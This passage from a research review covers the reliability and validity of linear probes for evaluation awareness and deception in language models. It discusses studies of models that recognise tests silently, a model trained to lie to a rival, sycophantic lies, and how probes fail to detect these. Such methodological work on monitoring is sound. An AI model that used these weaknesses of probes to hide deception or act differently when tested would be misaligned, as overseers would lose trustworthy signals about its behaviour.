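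Both estimates assume that the two measurements have independent errors. Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, works out what happens when they don't. If the true scores are stable and the errors correlate at $r_\varepsilon$, the measurements correlate at

$$r = \rho + r_\varepsilon(1-\rho)$$

With a reliability of 0.4 and an error correlation of 0.9, the correlation between two measurements is 0.94, so a poor measure looks excellent. This mistake is easy to make with language models. A model computes essentially the same activations every time it processes the same prompt, so the retest correlation is close to 1 however bad the measure is. Two halves of a test set that use the same prompt also share whatever error the prompt introduces.

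Measurement error also weakens correlations between measures. If the true correlation between A and B is $r$, the expected observed correlation is $r\sqrt{\rho_A\rho_B}$, where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose models' awareness of being tested has a true correlation of 0.6 with how much their behaviour improves under test, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The expected observed correlation is then 0.38. Detecting a correlation of 0.6 with 80% power takes about 20 models, but detecting 0.38 takes about 50.

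Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_A\rho_B}$ can give a poor estimate of the true one. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tried this on two scores of how hard images are for a classifier to learn, using two training runs. The corrected correlation was larger than 1 in magnitude in 70 of 100 image classes, because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero. They prove that under fairly general conditions the correction has an infinite mean squared error, even when separate runs supply the correlation and the reliabilities. Their alternative makes a correction only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides using their upper confidence bounds. In simulations with a reliability of 0.2, it more than halved the error with 500 units but usually made no correction with 50, so studies that compare a handful of models will rarely have enough data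 for it.

### Thresholds for groups and for single cases

*We need to talk about reliability* (Matheson, 2019) summarises the usual thresholds, which come from the psychometrician Jum Nunnally. Reliability should be at least 0.7 and preferably 0.8 for basic research, and at least 0.9 and preferably 0.95 for important decisions based on a score.

The thresholds differ because errors average out over a group. If the errors are independent, the mean of 100 people's scores has a tenth of the error of one person's score. A decision about one person is exposed to the whole error, whose typical size is the standard error of measurement, $s\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the observed scores. In units of that standard deviation:

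| Reliability | Standard error of measurement | Difference between two scores that error alone would exceed 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.52 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Even with a reliability of 0.9, the standard error of measurement is nearly a third of the scores' standard deviation. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls it misguided to conclude from a reliability above 0.80 or 0.90 that a test measures individuals precisely, and recommends looking at the standard error of measurement.

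Reliability depends on what is in the sample. In Matheson's example, a bathroom scale always ranks a brick above a feather, but this doesn't mean it can detect small differences between bricks. Similarly, a deception probe can have high reliability on a test set of blatant lies and plain facts and still be useless for borderline conversations. If a probe flags single conversations, the error in each score should be small compared with the distance between a typical score and the threshold.

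### Several sources of error

Classical test theory has a single error term. Probe scores vary with the prompt, the test items and the code, and a researcher needs to know which of these matters most. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, calls each such feature of the measurement a facet and estimates how much variance comes from each. For ranking models with $k$ prompts and $n$ blocks of test items, the reliability is

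$$E\rho^2(k,n) = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mw}/k + \sigma^2_{mi}/n + \sigma^2_{res}/kn}$$

The term $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance between models that would remain after averaging over all possible prompts and items. $\sigma^2_{mw}$ measures how much the differences between models change from prompt to prompt, $\sigma^2_{mi}$ measures the same for items, and $\sigma^2_{res}$ is the remaining variance.

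Suppose these four variances are 1, 2, 0.2 and 0.4. With one prompt and one block of items, the reliability is 0.28. A hundred times as many items would raise it only to 0.33, because the prompt term stays at 2. Ten prompts with the original items would raise it to 0.69.

A prompt that raises every model's score equally does not affect this coefficient, because the ranking stays the same. But it can change whether a score exceeds a fixed limit. The coefficient used for that purpose, the index of dependability (Φ), also counts these shared shifts as error. In an example from the US National Council on Measurement in Education's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), the variance between people is 0.25 and the error that affects rankings is 0.09, which gives a reliability of 0.74. Shared shifts add 0.03 to the error, so Φ is 0.68.

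### Thirty-six versions of one probe

To measure evaluation awareness, researchers often take the difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that read like ordinary use, and report how well this direction separates other prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) compared such scores across models and found that they rise with model size, but Manek (2026) found that they fall.

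Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested whether the choice of prompt could explain this. Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairings, and put identical task text inside all of them. The main experiment built a direction from each pairing in four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and scored it on 400 prompts from an existing benchmark with the labels "testing" and "deployment". The score is

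$$\max_\ell\, |\text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5|$$

over all layers $\ell$, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. Its correlation with the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pairing. It was positive for 21 pairings and negative for 15, and the correlations from both published studies fall within this range.

The following three pairings all use the same test framing, which tells the model that an oversight team is watching the session live:

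| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving an application's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Correlations over four points vary a lot by chance. Noël calculates that if the slopes were pure noise, there would still be a 0.83 probability of all six test framings showing both signs. Splitting the 400 scoring prompts in half gives better evidence. The 36 slopes from one half correlated with those from the other at 0.776, or 0.874 after the Spearman-Brown adjustment, so the slopes depend on the pairing. But both halves used the same four models, so this doesn't show that a pairing would give the same slope on other models.

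The directions also changed with the pairing. Across ten models from four families, directions from the same pairing but different halves of the task texts were practically identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairings had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in direction to a component that all pairings share, 40% to the test framing and 32% to the ordinary-use framing. The shared component is not negligible, and if the components are independent, averaging all 36 directions would raise its share to about 70%, because the parts specific to each framing would partly cancel.

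### How many prompts a comparison needs

Differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. With a single pairing, the reliability for ranking the models was 0.018, and Φ was 0.014. The models' ranking changed with the pairing, and this interaction was 13.4 times as large as the one between models and test items. Unlimited test items would therefore raise the reliability only to 0.021, while unlimited pairings with the existing items would raise it to 0.541.

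The 36 pairings also contain less information than 36 unrelated prompts, because each framing appears in six of them. Treating the pairings as independent gives the full design a reliability of 0.629, while accounting for the six-by-six structure gives 0.257. Ignoring that structure is a mistake similar to counting tokens from one answer as separate examples.

Noël estimates that a reliability of 0.80 takes about nine pairings if models differ as much as their published scores do. That assumption is generous, because the published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models span 0.102, but their scores averaged over pairings span only 0.023. With the variance Noël actually measured, adding pairings can't raise reliability to 0.80 on the existing items. Even with unlimited items, the formula implies that reaching 0.80 would take about 190 pairings.

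Differences in code mattered more than any other facet. Published descriptions of the method do not specify which layers enter the maximum, whether to drop the start token and blank tokens before averaging, whether to shorten long prompts, or which newline characters the prompt file uses. Noël wrote 12 implementations that all fit those descriptions, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance. Reliability was 0.526 with the implementation fixed and 0.041 when the result had to hold across implementations. At one point in the project, changing only the newline characters reversed the sign of a main result.

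Varying prompts and code takes little compute in this kind of work. The experiments on the ten main models took about six hours on one consumer graphics card, so limited compute does not justify using a single prompt.

### Scores of meaningless directions

A score of 0.2 means little without knowing what a direction with no content would score. Manek's direction is an average of differences between activations $a_i$ and $b_i$, taken over 204 questions with two versions of each. Noël randomly reversed the sign of each difference:

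$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = \pm 1$$

This keeps the data and the procedure but removes any consistent difference between the two versions, much as a control task does for a trained probe.

Manek's notebook contains two prompt formats and no record of which one produced the published numbers, so Noël tried both on four models. The meaningless directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. One model's published score was at least two standard deviations above the meaningless directions' score with the first format only, and two other models' scores met that threshold with the second format only. For the smallest model, whose published score is 0.211, the meaningless directions scored 0.148 with one format and 0.206 with the other.

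Taking the maximum over layers is one reason that meaningless directions score so well. Another is that the two classes of scoring prompts lie far apart. If $\delta$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within classes, a random direction has on average

$$d'^2 \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the trace, tr, is the total variance over all entries of the activation. For these prompts the formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and Noël measured 0.599.

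The classes are far apart partly because they look so different. The "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 for shuffled labels. This isn't a fair benchmark for the probe, because only the word classifier was trained on these labels. But any direction that tracks prompt format will score well here, even if it has nothing to do with evaluation (see the next section on nuisance attributes). A second concept, refusal, had the same problem. Across both concepts, only 3 of 11 model-concept combinations scored two standard deviations above their floor.

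Subtracting the floor did not fix the measure. Dividing the excess over the floor by the floor's standard deviation raised the reliability in a set of seven models from 0.123 to 0.484. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below their floor on average, so part of the improved reliability came from consistent differences in how far a model's direction fell short of a meaningless one.

### Two published claims

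Noël was able to reanalyse both earlier studies only because their data had been released. Chaudhary and colleagues reported a correlation of +0.600 between score and model size over 15 models. The correlation was still +0.561 after Noël subtracted the advantage from picking the best layer, so the relationship held. It has not yet been tested with the stricter comparison against meaningless directions, which would require new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters.

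Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because the small ones seemed unusually aware of being tested, and they cited reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions. In Noël's experiment, the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones with 18 of the 36 pairings. A model that had memorised the benchmark should score high with any pairing. Researchers cannot distinguish memorisation from an effect of the prompt by using a single prompt, so if they see a similar anomaly, they should try more prompts before excluding a model.

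Manek's main claim was that the layer where evaluation awareness peaks shifts with model size. When Noël resampled the test items, the peak moved across 26% of the layers in the median model and across 83% in the worst case. Scores are nearly the same across layers near the peak, so tiny changes decide which layer scores highest. Manek's claim may be true, but the data cannot establish it. Noël recommends reporting how often each layer scores highest across resamples, instead of a single peak.

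### How far Noël's result extends

The study's main weakness is that it estimates reliability from four models in one family, so its figure of 0.8% is very imprecise. Noël repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2. The model's share of the variance was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, and the reliability with one pairing was 0.067 and 0.263, respectively. Correlations with size were again positive in some cases and negative in others, although 67% were positive for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2. The basic finding therefore holds in all three families, but its magnitude varies a lot.

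The choice of models can also make reliability look better than it is. In an analysis of seven models from three families, the reliability for comparing families with one pairing was 0.00002. Adding a fourth family, SmolLM2, raised it to 0.640. All the SmolLM2 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the added variance between families came mostly from model size.

This shows that a score from one prompt is poor evidence about which models represent being tested more than others, though models may still represent it.

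### Circuits and bias scores

Studies of circuits have found similar instability. A circuit is a set of connections inside a network that is supposed to account for some behaviour. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in three language models and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56 when they resampled the input data and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. Changing the search settings sometimes produced an overlap below 0.1. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

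Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied all the settings at once for one task in GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 combinations of settings from published implementations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Mahale's code turned each circuit into a short statement of how many components it involves and which layers most of them are in. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. The method does better than chance, at least in this model, but two analysts using it could easily report contradictory results.

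*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) gives the most direct warning for probe researchers, though it studies a method that scores attention heads for social bias. The scores had a split-half reliability of about 0.95 in two models, which would satisfy Nunnally's strictest threshold. Alam also asked one of the models the same 60 questions with four different prompts, keeping the selected heads fixed, and the prompt alone explained 64% of the variance in the heads' score. Split-half reliability could not detect this because both halves contained the same prompts. The description of the method was also ambiguous about one step. In one model, the two possible readings led to sets of ten heads with only two in common.

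Only some of these results on circuits carry over to probes. A circuit depends on a cut-off, so a small change in a connection's score can add that connection to the circuit or remove it. A difference-of-means direction has no cut-off and changes smoothly with the data, which may be why Noël's directions barely changed between halves of the task texts. Using identical task text in both conditions also helped. With Manek's questions, which vary in wording, a direction from a single question had a cosine of 0.138 by the same measure, compared with 0.9925 for Noël's. But choosing the best layer or the top 20 heads does involve a cut-off, so the results on circuits apply directly to those choices.

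### What to average over

Averaging over prompts makes sense only if they are interchangeable. Li and Ni propose a rule for deciding this before the analysis. If the reported result specifies a setting, as "two-shot accuracy" specifies the number of solved examples in the prompt, researchers should treat each value of that setting as a separate question and report a result for each. If the result does not specify the setting and its values are interchangeable, they should average over it.

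Li and Ni applied the rule to 15 language models and 16 versions of each prompt, made by combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. They averaged over these versions but analyzed prompts with no solved examples separately from prompts with two. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.2-3B was 3.8 percentage points ahead of Qwen2-1.5B without examples and 16.6 points behind with two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen2 ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals in 270 comparisons, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them. They recommend keeping settings separate when it is unclear whether to average, because separating them unnecessarily only loses some statistical power.

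By this rule, some of Mahale's 73% disagreement rate is not error. The largest single contributor was the metric used to judge circuits, and different metrics arguably measure different things. With the metric fixed, the statements still differed 59% of the time.

Newline characters are never part of what a probe is meant to measure, so researchers should either fix them and report the choice, or average over them. If the claim is about "evaluation awareness" in general, they should average over wordings too. How to treat the kind of test is less clear. Noël's framings include a red-teaming exercise, a public leaderboard and a certification, and a model could reasonably react differently to each. Researchers who believe it does should report awareness of each kind separately, using several wordings for each. Noël wrote only one wording per framing, so we can't tell how much of the variation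 comes from the kind of test and how much from the wording.

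## Whether the score measures the named concept

A deception probe may do well on fresh data, beat every null model and give stable results across prompts because it tracks something that usually accompanies deception, rather than deception itself. Similarly, a bathroom scale's readings are almost the same every time and can be used to distinguish tall people from short ones well above chance, but the scale does not measure height.

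### Convergent and discriminant evidence

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a measure when no existing measure is good enough to check it against. Its example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, and with how much electric shocks impair the student's thinking. They should not correlate much with social class or career aims, whereas scores that measured ambition would.

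Construct validity depends on a network of predictions and is a matter of degree. For example, if creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40²) of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity.

Cronbach and Meehl also treat overly clean separation between groups as a warning sign. Churchgoers should score higher than other people on a scale of attitudes to the church, but the two groups should overlap because attendance is only a rough guide to attitude. The usual labels for evaluation awareness are just as rough, since they record which dataset a prompt came from rather than whether the model recognised a test. An AUROC of 1.00 on such labels therefore suggests that the probe detects the source dataset rather than evaluation awareness.

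Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of other traits. Every test combines a trait with a method, so two tests can agree merely because they share a method. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend measuring several traits by several methods and checking four things:

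1. Different methods of measuring one trait correlate substantially.
2. These correlations are higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They are also higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits have the same pattern of correlations with each other whatever the method.

Many published tests failed. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, peers' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. Three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, and at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used different methods. Measurement error lowers all such correlations, so *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes comparing correlations between the underlying traits, estimated from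 several indicators of each.

For a probe, the method includes the source and format of the texts. A minimal version of the matrix would use four probes, one for deception and one for hostility trained on chat transcripts, and a second pair trained on written reports. On new texts, the two deception probes should agree with each other more than either agrees with the hostility probe trained on the same format.

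### Equal accuracy with different contents

Accuracy cannot replace discriminant evidence, as a short proof shows. Let $T$ be the target concept and $N$ a nuisance attribute, each 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Under $s_2$, every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative one at most $\alpha$, which is below 1. Both scores therefore rank all positives above all negatives and have an AUROC of 1. But if $N$ changes while $T$ stays the same, $s_1$ stays the same and $s_2$ changes by $\alpha$. Real scores are noisy, so putting some weight on $N$ can raise the AUROC if $N$ is correlated with $T$ in the data, and choosing the most accurate probe can then favour one that also responds to $N$.

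The proof comes from *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026). Klein measured how large the problem is in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using restaurant reviews, biographies of surgeons and nurses, and Amazon product reviews, each with a named nuisance. In the main experiment, the nuisance agreed with the target in 90% of training texts. Klein fitted 70 standard probes for each setting and model, using ten variants of difference of means, logistic regression and partial least squares at each of seven layers.

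The central measurement uses edits that change only the nuisance. Crowd workers had already rewritten restaurant reviews to change the opinion of the food and leave the opinion of the service alone. For the biographies, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. For the Amazon reviews, it replaced phrases, for example "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation. Two other checks were placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, and two language models that judged whether each edit had changed what it should. The sensitivity to the nuisance is

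$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{\text{mean change in score when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{mean difference in score between the two classes of } T}$$

where the denominator comes from texts in which $T$ and $N$ are uncorrelated. For the score $T + \alpha N$ this equals $\alpha$.

To compare probes of equal accuracy, Klein needed to show that their accuracies were the same, which a non-significant difference cannot do. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof: two probes count as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their AUROCs lies entirely between −0.01 and +0.01. Among probes that were equivalent to the best one, the sensitivities were as follows:

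| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

In Qwen, changing only what a review said about the food therefore moved the "service" score between 54% and 83% of the way from one class to the other. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 1% to 6%. The best service probe had an AUROC of 0.966, but on reviews where the opinions of food and service conflicted, probes of nearly that accuracy scored only 0.44 to 0.69. (Only nine probes in this setting passed the equivalence test, and Klein chose the best probe on the test data, so the comparison is descriptive.)

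Convergent evidence did not reveal the fault. Editing the opinion of the service moved every leading probe's score by 84% to 119% of the class difference, as it should for a service score, but the same group's sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. Small differences in accuracy did not reveal it either, since the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

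The cause was mostly the probe's training data. In ordinary Amazon reviews, first-person wording is about equally common in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), while negation is twice as common in negative ones. Yet when Klein made each feature agree with the target label in 90% of the training texts, probes picked up first-person wording more than negation. When the nuisance feature and the target were uncorrelated in the training texts, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon settings, and to between 0.02 and 0.28 for the restaurant reviews in Qwen. Scores for individual reviews still shifted by a median of 0.25, but the increases and decreases largely cancelled. The remaining shift in the restaurant reviews may be partly due to the similarity between the directions for food and service, which have a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83.

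Researchers who can't balance their training data can still choose a better probe. Klein selected the probe with the highest AUROC on development texts where target and nuisance disagreed, which requires nuisance labels but no edits. In Qwen, this lowered the service probe's sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.54 and reduced ordinary AUROC by 0.012. Adding candidate probes that first project out the nuisance direction lowered the sensitivity to 0.34, with an AUROC loss of 0.007. It also lowered the occupation probe's sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.03, with a loss of 0.002. The losses in AUROC are small, but a service score with a sensitivity of 0.34 to food is still a poor measure of service.

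### How good the edits are

All these figures depend on the edits leaving the target unchanged. The two judges often disagreed, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.06 to 0.55. Klein kept only pairs that both judges accepted, which left 86 of the 210 restaurant edits. Crowd workers had also labeled the restaurant reviews, and by their labels 94% of the accepted pairs were correct, compared with 83% of all pairs. But this filter also removed half of the correct pairs.

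For the other datasets, Klein planted errors in accepted edits. Reversed opinions, changed occupations and garbled text passed both judges at most 10% of the time, but changes in the strength of an opinion passed up to 18% of the time. Two other language models checked a sample of accepted negation edits, and one rated 12% of them wrong and the other 22%. The small effects for negation are therefore uncertain. The large effect for food is more reliable, because people wrote those edits and filtering made the estimate smaller. For the leading Qwen probes, the food effect was 0.61 to 1.15 on all edits and 0.46 to 0.89 on accepted ones.

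Some nuisances can't be edited separately. In a further test on toxic comments, Klein swapped the religious or sexual group that a comment mentioned, and the judges accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other. Changing the group in a sentence about discrimination usually changes the claim. Deception probes may have similar trouble with nuisances such as talk of fraud. A probe that passes the test for one nuisance may also still fail for another that nobody tested.

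### Evaluation awareness or exam format

The usual training data for evaluation awareness contain a correlation between format and purpose that is as strong as Klein's. Test prompts look like exam questions and ordinary prompts look like chat, which is how Noël's word-counting classifier could tell them apart. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose by having a language model rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions. A standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. It classified none as evaluations when the rewriting made the tone academic without prescribing a format.

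Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. Its error on the rewritten requests was 7.2%, and it correctly labelled every conversational test prompt as an evaluation, whereas the standard probe had missed them all. But these prompts were opening lines from a dataset of dialogues that also supplied training examples. Opening lines contain little that would reveal a test, so the probe may have learned to recognise the dataset. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a genuine signal of context than *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) suggests.

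### A model that marks its own answers

Better labels would record what the model recognised on each prompt. Asking it afterwards does not provide them, because the question changes the input. The two common behavioural measures, asking the model and counting unprompted mentions, can also rank models in opposite orders. When the UK AI Security Institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

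Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to produce the label itself. (A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a property so they can study it.) They first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on examples that kept the sign in the final answer but had reasoning edited to mention neither evaluation nor the sign.

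When the system prompt identified it as one of these models, the model added the sign to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, 14.8% on a collection of real user conversations and 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the prompt also said that this was an evaluation, the HarmBench rate rose to 94.3%. When the prompt said that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset. So the sign depends on how the model classifies the situation, at least outside agentic tasks. In agentic tasks, the sign stayed rare even when the prompt said that this was an evaluation.

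Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using three kinds of tool built on the original model. The best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four datasets. The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, reached 0.72, and an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.63. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of at least ten versions, and because on one of the four datasets the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. On two of the other three datasets, the best probe was close to chance.

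This result is discouraging for efforts to detect silent evaluation awareness, but the sign used as the label also has problems with construct validity. It was more common on prompts that the original model had described as looking like test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42), and slightly less common where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09). A probe that detected such suspicions perfectly would therefore score badly against this label. The study also covers only one model and one training recipe.

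### Is deception one thing?

A name can also cover several different things, and then no single score can measure it well. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B. Each probe learned to distinguish activations after an instruction to be honest from activations on the same factual statements after an instruction to deceive. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

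They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and compared the resulting probes on ten datasets. A generic probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the generic probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

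The figure of 0.797 is too high because the best probe was chosen and scored on the same data. But the differences between probes are partly real. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On synthetic data with a known type of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases. The types overlap a great deal. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.97.

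Changing the instructions mattered much more than changing the facts, and Natarajan and colleagues conclude from this that the probes detect intent. That does not follow, because the instructions also differ in their wording. With only one pair of instructions for each type of deception, the design can't separate the type from the wording. Noël's study of evaluation awareness has the same problem.

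Types of deception may have something in common even when a probe transfers poorly between them. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe scored 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61 on three new kinds of deception, while probes trained on those kinds scored 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87 using the same 100 dimensions. Those dimensions therefore contained the information needed to detect the new kinds, but the first probe had found the wrong direction. *Rift* (2026) reports the most optimistic result, a detector that transferred between model families, but this transfer was fragile once honest and deceptive texts had the same length.

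Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specific truth directions coexist. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical) worked well on the other four. But they barely beat chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer for the user's. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that a general truth direction exists.

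A single probe can detect several kinds of lie without measuring a general concept of deception. Suppose factual lies shift activations along $v_1$ and sycophantic lies shift them along a perpendicular direction $v_2$. A probe along $v_1 + v_2$ would detect both, even though the two shifts have no common component. Testing the probe on a kind of lie absent from its training data would distinguish a general direction from such a sum. This test also matters for monitoring, because a developer can't train on every kind of deception in advance.

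### Truth or the model's preferred answer

Truth probes have another strong candidate for a nuisance, which is how likely the model is to give the answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this is most of what such probes read. They group all the continuations of a question $q$ that lead to the same answer $a$ into an answer basin, whose mass is their total probability:

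$$m_q(a) = P(\text{the model's continuation of } q \text{ gives the answer } a)$$

If a model answers "51" to a sum 70% of the time, however it words the answer, the basin of "51" has a mass of 0.7. The hypothesis is that a shared direction orders the activations after an answer by that answer's mass. Because models usually answer easy questions correctly, a probe for mass will look like a probe for truth on those questions.

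Yu and colleagues tested this by separating mass from correctness. They trained some probes on questions where the model preferred the correct answer, and others on questions where it preferred a wrong one. In both groups, correct answers were the positive class. On the same new questions, the first group chose correct answers more often than a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, and the second group did so less often than the baseline. This happened in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets.

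Other probes were trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one the model preferred. On a set of science questions, these probes chose the correct answer 78% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50% for the baseline. In a steering experiment, a vector built to steer the model toward correct answers steered it toward wrong ones wherever it already preferred them.

These results show that mass is easy to read from activations and that truth probes readily learn it, but they don't rule out other information about truth in the activations. In the second group's training data, mass predicted the labels perfectly in reverse, and Klein's results suggest that a probe will learn such a correlation even when a cleaner signal is available. A better test would be to train a probe on correct and wrong answers of equal mass. Yu and colleagues show that correct and wrong answers overlap more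 as their masses become equal, but only in low-dimensional projections, which can hide a direction that a trained probe would find.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) offers partial support from conversations. Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied it without retraining when the user asked again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but it also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong one. The score therefore seemed to follow the answer the model kept. However, four other models did not show this pattern on questions left out of the probe's training.

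*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a probe can detect more than the model's preferred answer. In its experiment, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, and training rewards the model for telling the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. A trained Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. This does not necessarily mean that the model had learned to hide the truth.

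The labels alone can explain the failure. With an ally, the truth and the answer that the task calls for are identical, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. With a rival they are opposites, and the probe's two AUROCs must add up to exactly 1:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1$$

So a score of 0.006 for truth is a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, as the answer-basin hypothesis predicts. But when Jayabahu trained the probe on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, it scored 1.000 with rivals. The truth was still readable even while the model assigned its probability to the lie. A probe meant to catch lies therefore needs training examples in which the model favours a false answer.

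It is unclear how much of the gain comes from separating the labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data. The probe may also have read a copy of the bit carried over from the prompt. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit, but none of the models tested lied reliably in that version.

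## Steering experiments and their controls

A good detection score does not show whether later layers respond to a direction, so researchers add the direction to the activations and see what the model writes. Because they choose when to add it, a consistent change in the output must come from adding it.

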